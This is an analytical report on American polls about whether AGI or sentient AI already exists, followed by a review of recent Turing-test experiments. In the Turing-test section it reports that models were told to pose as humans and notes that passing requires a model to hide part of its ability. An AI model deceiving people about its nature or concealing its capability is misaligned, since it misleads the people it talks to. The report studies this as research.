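| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
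|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 21% | 46% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 19% | 48% |
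| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% |

Translation and software were the only tasks at which most respondents thought AI was at least as good as professionals. By the public's estimate in August 2025, AI was therefore well short of Morris and colleagues' "competent" level, which also compares AI with skilled people.

On software, "better" led "worse" by 2 points, the same as AI's lead over the average programmer in July 2026. Creating software and thinking are different, so the matching leads don't prove that opinion didn't change. But they give no sign that nearly a year of rapid progress in AI coding had changed many people's views.

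### How close is "the average person" to AGI?

Legg's "minimal AGI" also uses the average person as its standard, so a headline writer could easily report the 58% as "most Americans think AGI is here".

That would go too far, mainly because YouGov asked for one overall comparison. A respondent could weigh AI's broad general knowledge against its weak humor and decide that it thinks better than a typical person. Burnell and colleagues would judge each faculty separately, so strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in another.

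An earlier survey of the American public, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also used a definition that rules out averaging across tasks. *High-level machine intelligence* describes a milestone at which machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". The phrase "at each task" makes this far more demanding than YouGov's question, although both refer to a middling human. GovAI asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years, so its results are forecasts and don't show whether people thought existing systems had reached it.

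Many of YouGov's respondents evidently thought AI was better at some kinds of question than others. Since 37% thought it was worse than people at creative questions, no more than 63% can have thought it matched or beat people on all three of facts, reasoning and creativity. The real figure is probably well below that, because some respondents were unsure and others will have rated AI worse than people on reasoning but not on creativity.

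The question behind the 58% is even further from the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about work. Someone could believe that AI thinks better than the average person but would do very badly as a plumber, nurse or shop manager.

On the other hand, some of the 29% who said "worse" might agree that AGI exists. A respondent who cares mainly about generality, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do, could consistently rank AI below the average person and still call it AGI. So YouGov's figures don't set an upper or lower limit on the share of Americans who would have said in July 2026 that AGI had arrived.

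### What "most robots" does to the answer

Single polls like these can't show whether opinion is changing. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and names two YouGov trackers among the few sources. For one of them, YouGov has asked American adults twice a year since January 2021 which statement about robot intelligence they most agree with. The options are that most robots "have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans", that robots will be able to do so in the future, and that they never will, along with "none of these" and "don't know".

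Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) lists 11 waves of 1,001 to 1,085 people each, four before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and seven after. As of Our World in Data's September 2026 update, the series ended on 31 December 2025, so it doesn't cover reactions to the models of 2026. With about 1,000 people per wave, a change of less than roughly 4 points between consecutive waves could be chance.

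The word "most" sets a strange standard. Suppose someone believes that the best chatbot is more intelligent than any human, but that most robots, such as vacuum cleaners, are not. Taken literally, the first statement is false for her, so she has to choose either the statement about the future, although she thinks the event has already happened, or "none of these". No statement fits people who consider AI about as intelligent as humans, because all three are about higher intelligence. In July 2026, a quarter of Americans thought AI and the average person were about equally intelligent.

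Hardly anyone should agree with the statement if they read it literally. Yet in an older British poll, YouGov found that 21% thought robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, while 38% thought they eventually would and 20% doubted they ever would. The 21% probably weren't thinking of factory welding arms. Many people probably overlook the word "most" and answer the simpler question of whether machines are now cleverer than humans. Our World in Data also shortens the answer to "Robots smarter than humans now" in the public title of its data series.

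The tracker is therefore a poor guide to how many people think human-level AI exists. Repeating the same question can still measure change, since the same misreadings should affect every wave, but only if people keep picturing the same thing. In early 2021 the word "robot" probably suggested a machine with arms or wheels. After ChatGPT, some respondents may have begun to include chatbots. A rise in the first answer could then come from a higher opinion of AI or from more people counting chatbots as robots.

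### The first machine as smart as a human

The polling company Public First asked Americans a question that requires only one machine to qualify, rather than the majority that "most robots" requires. The 2024 version, in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), asked when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human". Of the respondents, 28% said this had already happened, and 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, a figure that presumably includes the 28%.

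The company had asked about this a year earlier, in an online poll of 2,052 adults from 8 to 19 March 2023. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in a report with the same title, give inconsistent results. The share who thought human-level AI already existed is 28% in the summary but 21% in the main text, and the typical expected arrival date is 2023 to 2029 in the summary but 2030 to 2039 in the main text. Belief that human-level AI existed either stayed the same over the following year or rose by 7 points, depending on which figure is correct.

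Public First also asked which abilities an AI would need in order to match human intelligence. In 2023 the most popular requirement was holding a conversation with a human (47%), followed by creativity (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). Only 12% said that an AI could never be as smart as a human. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation, so anyone who considered that sufficient had good reason to say that AI had matched human intelligence. In 2024 more than 40% said that an AI would have to be able to feel emotions. None of the AGI definitions that Morris and colleagues classify requires emotion, so a respondent with this view could deny that a machine was as smart as a human even if it met all of those definitions.

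In another question in the 2023 poll, respondents picked the animal they thought was closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI at the time. The most common answer after "don't know" was a human adult, at 29%. A dog got 10%, a pig 2% and a sheep 1%.

The public knew less about what AI could do. Only 54% of respondents in 2023 believed that AI could play chess at a human level, although computers had been beating the best players since the 1990s. Some 38% thought it could write computer programs at that level, 27% that it could make up a funny new joke and 15% that it could provide therapy. A year later, people tended to think that AI models were best at mathematics and worst at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues say that almost the reverse was true of LLMs in 2024. Many respondents were apparently describing a traditional computer. If so, the 28% who said that an AI as smart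 as a human already existed were not necessarily those most impressed by LLMs, and some who said otherwise may not have known what LLMs could do.

### "Capable of achieving" AGI

*National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), by the American polling company Morning Consult, asked 2,203 adults, "do you believe existing AI tools are capable of the following?" One item was "Achieving artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The survey ran online from 3 to 6 April 2023, about three weeks after the release of GPT-4. Before asking this question, Morning Consult described AGI as the ability of a machine "to perform any tasks that a human is capable of". It also told respondents that some technology companies had claimed signs of AGI in their products, and that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a pause in AI development.

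| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Yes, definitely | 21% |
| Yes, probably | 49% |
| No, probably not | 19% |
| No, definitely not | 11% |

Seven in ten said yes, the highest share in any of these polls, but the phrase "capable of achieving" makes it unclear what they were agreeing to. Respondents could have meant that ChatGPT was already AGI (a verdict), that it would become AGI with further training (a forecast), or that tools of that general kind would lead to AGI one day (an opinion about method). Morning Consult's own article on the results, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, is ambiguous in the same way, since it says that AI tools "could achieve" AGI.

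The 70% figure is hardly credible as a judgment that AGI already existed. The definition covers "any tasks", with no exception for physical ones, and in April 2023 no chatbot could cook dinner or change a nappy. In the same poll, 61% said existing tools were capable of achieving "AI singularity", which Morning Consult described as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. It is much more likely that respondents were talking about the tools' potential than that a large majority of Americans thought the software of early 2023 could already surpass people at everything.

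The poll's format probably raised the figure too. Respondents had just read that technology companies saw signs of AGI and that famous people in the industry were worried about AI, and they had no "don't know" option. Of the 2,203 respondents, 841 had heard little or nothing about either AGI or the singularity, yet about 55% of those 841 said that existing tools could achieve AGI, according to a calculation from Morning Consult's tables. Most respondents (67%) had not used an AI application in the previous month.

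Some 59% of adults claimed to have heard "a lot" or "some" about AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Todd's figure of roughly 10% of the public who seemed to know what the letters stand for. Morning Consult had spelled out and explained the term, which made it easier to recognise, but people also tend to claim familiarity with things that sound real. To detect this, the next survey included an invented company called Talos Systems.

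### How many years until the first AGI?

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three waves. The main survey has 86 questions, largely about whether AI has a mind and how people should treat it. The institute gave it to 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 in the spring of 2023, then gave a one-off supplement of 111 questions to another 1,099 between May and July 2023. People who had taken one wave could not take the next.

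The questions about AGI appeared only in the supplement, so AIMS has no earlier answers for comparison. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that the institute recruited respondents through several commercial panels and weighted them to match census figures for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The questionnaire asked respondents to guess how many years it would be until the "first artificial general intelligence" was created, and asked the same about the first "human-level AI" and the first "artificial superintelligence".

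Pauketat and colleagues defined "sentience" and "large language models" for respondents but left these three terms undefined to see how people responded to the words themselves. This approach, the opposite of Morning Consult's, avoids pushing respondents towards the researchers' idea of AGI, but then nobody can tell what idea respondents had instead.

In Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), the median guess was two years until AGI and five years until both human-level AI and superintelligence. Counting from summer 2023, that puts AGI in mid-2025 and superintelligence in mid-2028. The medians exclude people who thought the milestone would never arrive, so they overstate how soon the typical American expected it.

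These answers make little sense if respondents used the terms as researchers usually do. Many researchers treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same thing, yet the public expected AGI three years earlier, a difference that has more to do with the words than with the technology. Superintelligence should take longer than human-level AI, or at the earliest arrive at the same time, but the median estimates for the two were identical. Respondents may have answered "five years" to any question about very advanced AI, meaning "fairly soon".

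It is also hard to tell from a median how many people believed that AGI had already arrived. The median could be two years if nobody believed this, or if just under half of those included in the calculation did. An estimate of two years is close to a yes, but a verdict question is meant to separate people who think AGI will arrive soon from those who think it already has.

The supplement also blurred that difference when it repeated an April 2023 YouGov question about how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". Besides choosing a degree of likelihood, people could answer that it already was. Pauketat and colleagues combined these answers with "somewhat likely" and "very likely" into a single percentage. That is reasonable for measuring how many people take the possibility seriously, but it mixes people who thought AI had already surpassed us with people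 who only expected it to. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results* list "It already is" separately, which is more useful here.

The short AIMS forecasts also conflict with Americans' answers about specific tasks. In August 2025, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals at 22 tasks in ten years. A majority expected AI to be better only at translation (57%). Fewer than half expected this of creating software (44%) or scientific research (34%), and only 17% expected it of running a business. Yet the median AIMS respondent in 2023 had expected superintelligence within five years. The samples differed and the polls were two years apart, but AI improved in that time, which should have made people more confident in it. Many Americans seem willing to accept that superintelligence is near until they are asked about particular tasks.

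## How many people think AI is already sentient?

About 17% of American adults think that some current AIs are sentient, according to the latest wave of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. The survey questioned 1,344 people in November 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It defines sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The share was 18% in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

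General intelligence is about what a system can do, while sentience is about whether it feels anything. The definitions of AGI from Legg, the Hendrycks group and OpenAI's charter are all based on performance. In principle, a system could have either general intelligence or sentience without the other. A mouse that feels pain is sentient even though it can't draft a contract, and a machine might draft contracts, prove theorems and run a company without feeling anything.

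Press reports sometimes treat sentience and AGI as the same. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) covered the latest AIMS results and explained AGI as "sentient machines". Anyone who learned the term from that article could easily mistake the 17% for the share of Americans who think AGI has arrived.

Pollsters ask about sentience mainly for ethical reasons, because many philosophers think that a being that can suffer deserves some moral consideration, whatever its intelligence. The subject made headlines in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's language models might be sentient. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic has since begun to assess the possible welfare of its models, and that Microsoft's head of AI has called such research "premature,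 and frankly dangerous".

### The AIMS question

AIMS respondents can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient. In the spring of 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). Excluding the unsure respondents would raise the "yes" share to 31%.

Because the question uses the word "any," respondents can answer yes if they believe that a single sentient machine exists anywhere in the world. This is a lower bar than the "most robots" in YouGov's tracker. The institute also uses "robots/AIs" very broadly. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues told respondents that the term covered robots, computer programs that solve problems, and virtual copies of human brains.

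The supplement also had a separate question about ChatGPT. Pauketat and colleagues report that 10% thought it was sentient, compared with 20% who thought that some AI was. At least half of the people who thought some AI was sentient therefore didn't say that ChatGPT was, although it was the best-known AI at the time. Perhaps they were picturing a humanoid robot, or a more advanced system that a laboratory was keeping secret.

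The overall share of respondents who think AI is already sentient has hardly changed in five years. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reported 18.06% in late 2021. The share was 18.8% in 2023, 17% in 2024 and about 17% in 2026. With samples of this size, a difference of up to about 3 points between two waves could be chance, so the surveys could have missed a small change. They would have detected a large one, but found none even as AI went from rudimentary chatbots to systems that solve research-level mathematics.

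One explanation is that people base their answers on general views about what kinds of things can feel, and better chatbots do little to change those views. Their answers about whether AI could ever be sentient fit this explanation. In 2021, 35% said it was possible, 24% said it was not and 42% were unsure, and the 2024 figures were almost identical. In both years, about half as many people thought sentient AI already existed as thought it was possible.

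Another explanation is that more lifelike chatbots have persuaded some people that AI is sentient while daily use has disillusioned others, and the two changes have cancelled out. Surveys by the Sentience Institute provide some evidence for this too. More people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 these perceptions had fallen back to their 2021 level. The institute questions different people in each wave, so it can't tell how many individuals have changed their minds.

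The figure also depends on where the respondents come from. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the usual AIMS sample of 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial panels with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where academics recruit paid participants. Both samples date from late 2024.

| Answer (before weighting) | Usual AIMS sample | Prolific sample |
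|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| No existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |

The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI than the usual sample. About 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. Yet Pauketat and colleagues found that these differences did not reliably explain the gaps between the samples in broader attitudes, such as how much of a mind people saw in AI. Neither group was a probability sample, so "one in six" could be off by more than the margin of error.

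### Researchers and the public in May 2024

Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, and put the same questions to AI researchers and the public. They emailed a random sample of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part, and each received the equivalent of $50. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so people are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in machine consciousness. The public sample was 825 American adults recruited through Prolific. The survey ran from 8 to 30 May 2024, more than a year before GPT-5 and more than two years before Astra.

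Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience, which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". This includes perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure or pain, so it is broader than sentience as the Sentience Institute defines it in AIMS. A machine that had visual experiences but never felt pleasure or pain would have subjective experience but would not be sentient by the AIMS definition.

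Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. After Dreksler and colleagues removed inconsistent answers, such as a lower probability for 2100 than for 2034, the results for 2024 came from 265 researchers and 368 members of the public.

| Probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
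|---|---|---|
| In 2024: median | 1% | 5% |
| In 2024: mean | 12% | 16% |
| In 2024: middle half of answers | 0–10% | 0–25% |
| By 2034: median | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100: median | 70% | 60% |

A few very high answers can pull up the mean but barely affect the median, which is the middle answer. The mean here is twelve times the median because most researchers gave answers close to zero while a minority gave much higher ones.

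Based on the table, the top quarter of researchers gave answers averaging at least 38%. The lowest quarter answered 0%, the next quarter at most 1% and the third quarter at most 10%, so together these three groups contributed less than 3 points to the mean of 12.5%. The top quarter must have contributed the remaining 9.7 points or so. The same calculation for the public gives a top quarter averaging at least 35%.

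Half of the AI researchers put the chance at 1% or less, while a sizeable minority treated it as a serious possibility, so it would be misleading to say that AI researchers put it at 12%. Some of that minority may simply not have known, since people asked for a probability sometimes say 50% when they have no idea. The public's answers were more spread out and might have been higher with a different sample, given how sceptical Prolific users were in the AIMS comparison.

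Most respondents who thought AI was unlikely to have experiences in 2024 still thought it might have them eventually. The median researcher put the chance that no AI ever will at 10%, and the median member of the public put it at 25%. Both groups were also unsure whether people could tell if such a system existed, with the median respondent in each group putting the likelihood at 60%.

In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale. About two-thirds chose a rating above the bottom of the scale, which counted as attributing at least some possibility of experience. The comparable group in Dreksler and colleagues' public sample is everyone who answered above 0%, which was between half and three-quarters of respondents. Most people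 can therefore allow for some possibility of experience in AI even if the typical person thinks it very unlikely.

Philosophers were more dismissive, at least before ChatGPT. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 3% thought AI systems of the time were conscious and 82% thought they were not.

The public samples in AIMS and both 2024 studies are all American. They can't be used to estimate opinion worldwide, because views of what has a mind could easily differ between cultures.

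### Does human-level performance require experience?

If people believed that only a sentient machine could match human abilities, their answers about sentience would also be evidence of their views on AGI. Dreksler and colleagues tested for this belief by listing 13 tasks and asking which ones an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. The table shows the share of respondents who said each task would require it.

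| Task | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Make a film that resonates with people | 30% | 51% |
| Compose evocative music | 27% | 46% |
| Act as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Chat convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
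| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
| Write a bestseller | 16% | 26% |
| Compose a top-40 song | 13% | 24% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

For every task on the list, researchers were less likely than the public to consider experience necessary, and there was no task for which a majority of researchers did. The gap was widest for judging (28 points) and narrowest for scientific theories (7 points). Only about a quarter of the public thought that writing a bestseller required experience, but more than half thought that writing a complex book did. They seem to have believed that a machine without feelings could write something that sells but would struggle with work that calls for depth or sympathy.

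The belief that some tasks require subjective experience may affect how the public rates current AI. In 2024, therapy was the task people most often thought required it, and in YouGov's August 2025 poll, respondents rated AI worst compared with professionals at therapy. Some of those respondents may have been judging whether a therapist should have subjective experience rather than how good a chatbot's advice is.

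Most people in both groups thought that an AI could develop scientific theories, teach or get rich without subjective experience. In their view, then, a machine could meet much of any definition of AGI without feeling anything. Morris and colleagues' scheme requires good performance on most tasks but not all, so a machine might qualify as AGI under that scheme even if it could never be a good therapist.

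Other results suggest that people separate thinking from feeling. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, AIMS respondents rated existing AI at 67.1 out of 100 on average for thinking analytically, but only 36.5 for having feelings. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked to what extent the LLMs of the time had each of 14 capacities, then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. Thinking analytically and being rational fell into one group, and having feelings and experiencing emotions into another. Being friendly with humans fell into the same group as thinking analytically, so respondents apparently saw a chatbot's friendliness as a skill rather than a sign of warmth.

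Forecasts from 2023 are weaker evidence. Pauketat and colleagues report median guesses of five years until sentient AI in the main AIMS survey and two years until AGI in the supplement. This difference may not show that people saw them as separate milestones, because five years was also the median for human-level AI and superintelligence, and may have meant little more than "fairly soon".

A comparison with YouGov's July 2026 poll is more convincing. In that poll, 58% of Americans said AI could think at least as well as the average person. Four months later, only 17% told the Sentience Institute that some AI was sentient. Even if everyone in that 17% also thought AI at least matched the average person, about 41% of Americans would hold that view without saying that any AI is sentient. That is about seven in ten of those who rated AI's thinking that highly. These figures are rough because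 the polls used different panels, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

A "yes" on sentience is therefore poor evidence that a respondent would also say "yes" on AGI. She might think that a robot somewhere has feelings as simple as an insect's and still consider every existing machine far less capable than a person.

A "no" on sentience can be more informative about AGI, depending on what else the respondent believes. If someone thinks that AGI must be able to do every job a person can, and that only a being with feelings can be a good therapist, then saying that no existing AI is sentient commits them to saying that AGI has not arrived. The same answer implies nothing about AGI if they think that no job requires feelings. Since 68% of the public but only 43% of researchers thought that therapy requires experience, a "no" from a member of the public is more likely to rule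 out AGI as well.

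## What do large Turing tests show about lay judgments?

Polls about AI depend on what respondents mean by words such as "intelligent" and "AGI". A Turing test avoids those words by having a person chat by text and then say whether the partner was a human or a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. Nobody asked them whether GPT-4.5 was intelligent, so it is debatable what the result shows about their opinion of AI.

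### Turing's game and its two modern forms

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the "imitation game" in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" He began with a game between people, in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer a judge's written questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. His benchmark was therefore the judge's error rate in the game between people, according to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025).

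Many accounts give a different pass mark, which is fooling at least 30% of judges. It comes from Turing's prediction that by around 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues and *Who are you?* (2026) both point out that this was a forecast, not a definition of success. The organisers of a 2014 contest nevertheless treated it as the standard, and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed because it had fooled 33% of the judges.

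Modern experiments use two versions of the Turing test. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing suggested a similar test in 1952, with a jury as the judge, but gave no benchmark for it. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and has to pick the human.

In a three-party test, exactly one of the judge's two partners is human, and the judge must choose which. Judges who can't tell the partners apart, whether gullible or suspicious, will therefore call the machine human in half of games, which is a pass rate of 50%.

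A two-party test has no such fixed point. Suppose a judge assumes that nearly everyone she meets online is human, and says so 90% of the time. A machine she can't distinguish from a person will have a 90% pass rate with her, but might have only a 30% pass rate with a judge who suspects everybody. If judges call people human with probability *h* and machines human with probability *m*, and meet equal numbers of each, they will be right with probability (*h* + 1 − *m*)/2, which is 50% whenever *m* equals *h*. The natural comparison for a machine's pass rate is therefore the pass rate of real people with the same judges.

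### Tests with one partner

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test so far, an online game by the Israeli company AI21 Labs. More than 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, with a limit of 20 seconds and 100 characters per message, so each side usually sent four or five messages. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each bot had a persona with a name, a job and a home town, and some left the chat after offensive messages or made spelling mistakes.

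Jones and Bergen then ran two experiments with a five-minute limit. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) analyzes 4,730 games played on a public website by volunteers recruited through social media. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports on 500 paid participants who played one game each. Both experiments included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules and understands nothing. If judges were inattentive or guessing, ELIZA would do about as well as everything else.

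The table shows how often judges said that their partner was human.

| Two-party test | Language models | ELIZA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", 2023 | 40% (all bots) | Not included | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | 50% (GPT-4 with its best prompt) | 22% | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | 54% (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-3.5) | 22% | 67% |

Players of the AI21 game could tell bots from people to some extent. They were right about bots only 60% of the time, which on its own looks close to chance, but they called people human far more often than they called bots human. Some players pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by humans. This probably lowered the share of people judged human.

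In 2024, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That was not significantly different from the 50% mark that Jones and Bergen had chosen in advance, so they reported a pass. However, judges called real people human significantly more often. By the formula above, judges who talked to people and GPT-4 equally often would have been right a little over 56% of the time. The judges did poorly, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a person.

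The choice of judges seems to matter too. In 2023, GPT-3.5 never scored above 20%, and it scored 14% with the persona that worked best for GPT-4, though in only 28 games. In 2024, a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 scored 50% with an adapted form of that persona. The 2023 judges had sought out a Turing test for entertainment and could play repeatedly, while the 2024 judges played once for money.

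### Tests with a human and a machine at once

A direct comparison should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare its answers with a real person's. Language models did badly in early tests of this kind. Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions closely, with no time limit and non-expert judges. All but one of the 37 judges at a New Zealand university identified GPT-4-Turbo as the computer. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which 43% of judges correctly identified the man. That result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which supports using 50% as a benchmark.

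Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments first appeared in 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website also used by several of the sentience surveys. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with the human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

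Every language model received the rules, some recent news, and instructions to convince the judge that it was human. Models in the persona condition were also told to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| System | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
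| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both GPT-4.5 and Llama (an open-weight model from Meta) passed the test, which required that judges identify the human no better than chance. The same judges did detect ELIZA, which suggests that the experiment wasn't simply too small, or the judges too careless, to find a difference. Carelessness also can't explain why judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human well over 50% of the time.

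A pass rate of 73% also means that judges could, in a sense, tell GPT-4.5 from a person. The two conversations differed consistently enough for them to pick GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each partner with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. The human players had no coaching, and they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like a teenager who uses slang.

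The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots. Even so, when one of the two participants was GPT-4.5 with the persona, they judged it to be the human more than two-thirds of the time.

### Longer conversations, expert judges and voice

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen added a 15-minute version, in which no one could stop early. It had 205 participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 was picked over the real human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. Judges picked ELIZA in only 17%. The extra time helped judges rule out a simple chatbot but not identify the human when the alternative was a modern language model.

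A Finnish experiment from May 2026 had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected their judges to be able to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human, because it was trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They preregistered this prediction, but it failed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were too unsure to count either way.

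In the Finnish games, the average judge asked only about five questions while also answering someone else's. The questioning was therefore less thorough than the games' length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. The sample was also small. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the shares of right and wrong verdicts is about 33 percentage points, so a moderate ability to spot the machine could have gone unnoticed.

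There is less evidence about expert judges. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in the early 1990s, used expert judges and ended without awarding its grand prize, but almost all of its entrants predated modern language models. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and they suggest that future research do so. In their 2026 results, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at identifying the human, and neither were frequent chatbot users. This is only weak evidence about how specialists would do, because knowing how a chatbot works is different from having practised detecting one.

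In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and had to identify which one was between two humans. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, which suggests that human and machine conversation still differ in ways a careful reader can find. If that is also true of the conversations in Jones and Bergen's tests, the high pass rates are partly due to lay judges missing those differences.

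AI systems are much easier to tell from people in speech than in text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Judges listened to recorded dialogues, typically of 20 to 60 seconds, rather than talking to the systems, and said whether a particular speaker was human. In 2,968 judgments collected by September 2025, they called the systems human 7% to 31% of the time. They called real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

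Li and colleagues also had people rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems were close to human level at staying logical and remembering what had been said. Their weaknesses included mechanical rhythm, a lack of "um" and breathing sounds, flat emotion and an assistant-like manner. The weaknesses that made them fail the test have almost nothing to do with reasoning ability. The systems are more than a year old, so voice systems in late 2026 may well do better.

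In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the Turing test beyond conversation. They ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, including conversation, image captioning, word association and object detection, and found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing.

### What the judges looked for

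Turing imagined a judge who would ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Real judges mostly make small talk. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games of 2026, judges asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A judge could do several of these in one game.)

Judges most often gave reasons related to linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a turn of phrase that felt human, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a partner who kept dodging questions. Many judges could only report a gut feeling. In the 2024 experiment, 43% of reasons concerned style, 24% concerned personality and other social or emotional qualities, and 10% concerned knowledge and reasoning.

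When knowledge did matter, it often made a partner seem less human. In 2026, one of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the partner didn't know something, because language models can answer many questions that people can't. To pass, a model must therefore display only part of its ability.

Some of the clues judges often relied on misled them. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts on individual answers. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. ChatGPT had written most of these answers. Players of "Human or Not?" expected bots to be polite, and they recognised vulgar bots only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for bots in general.

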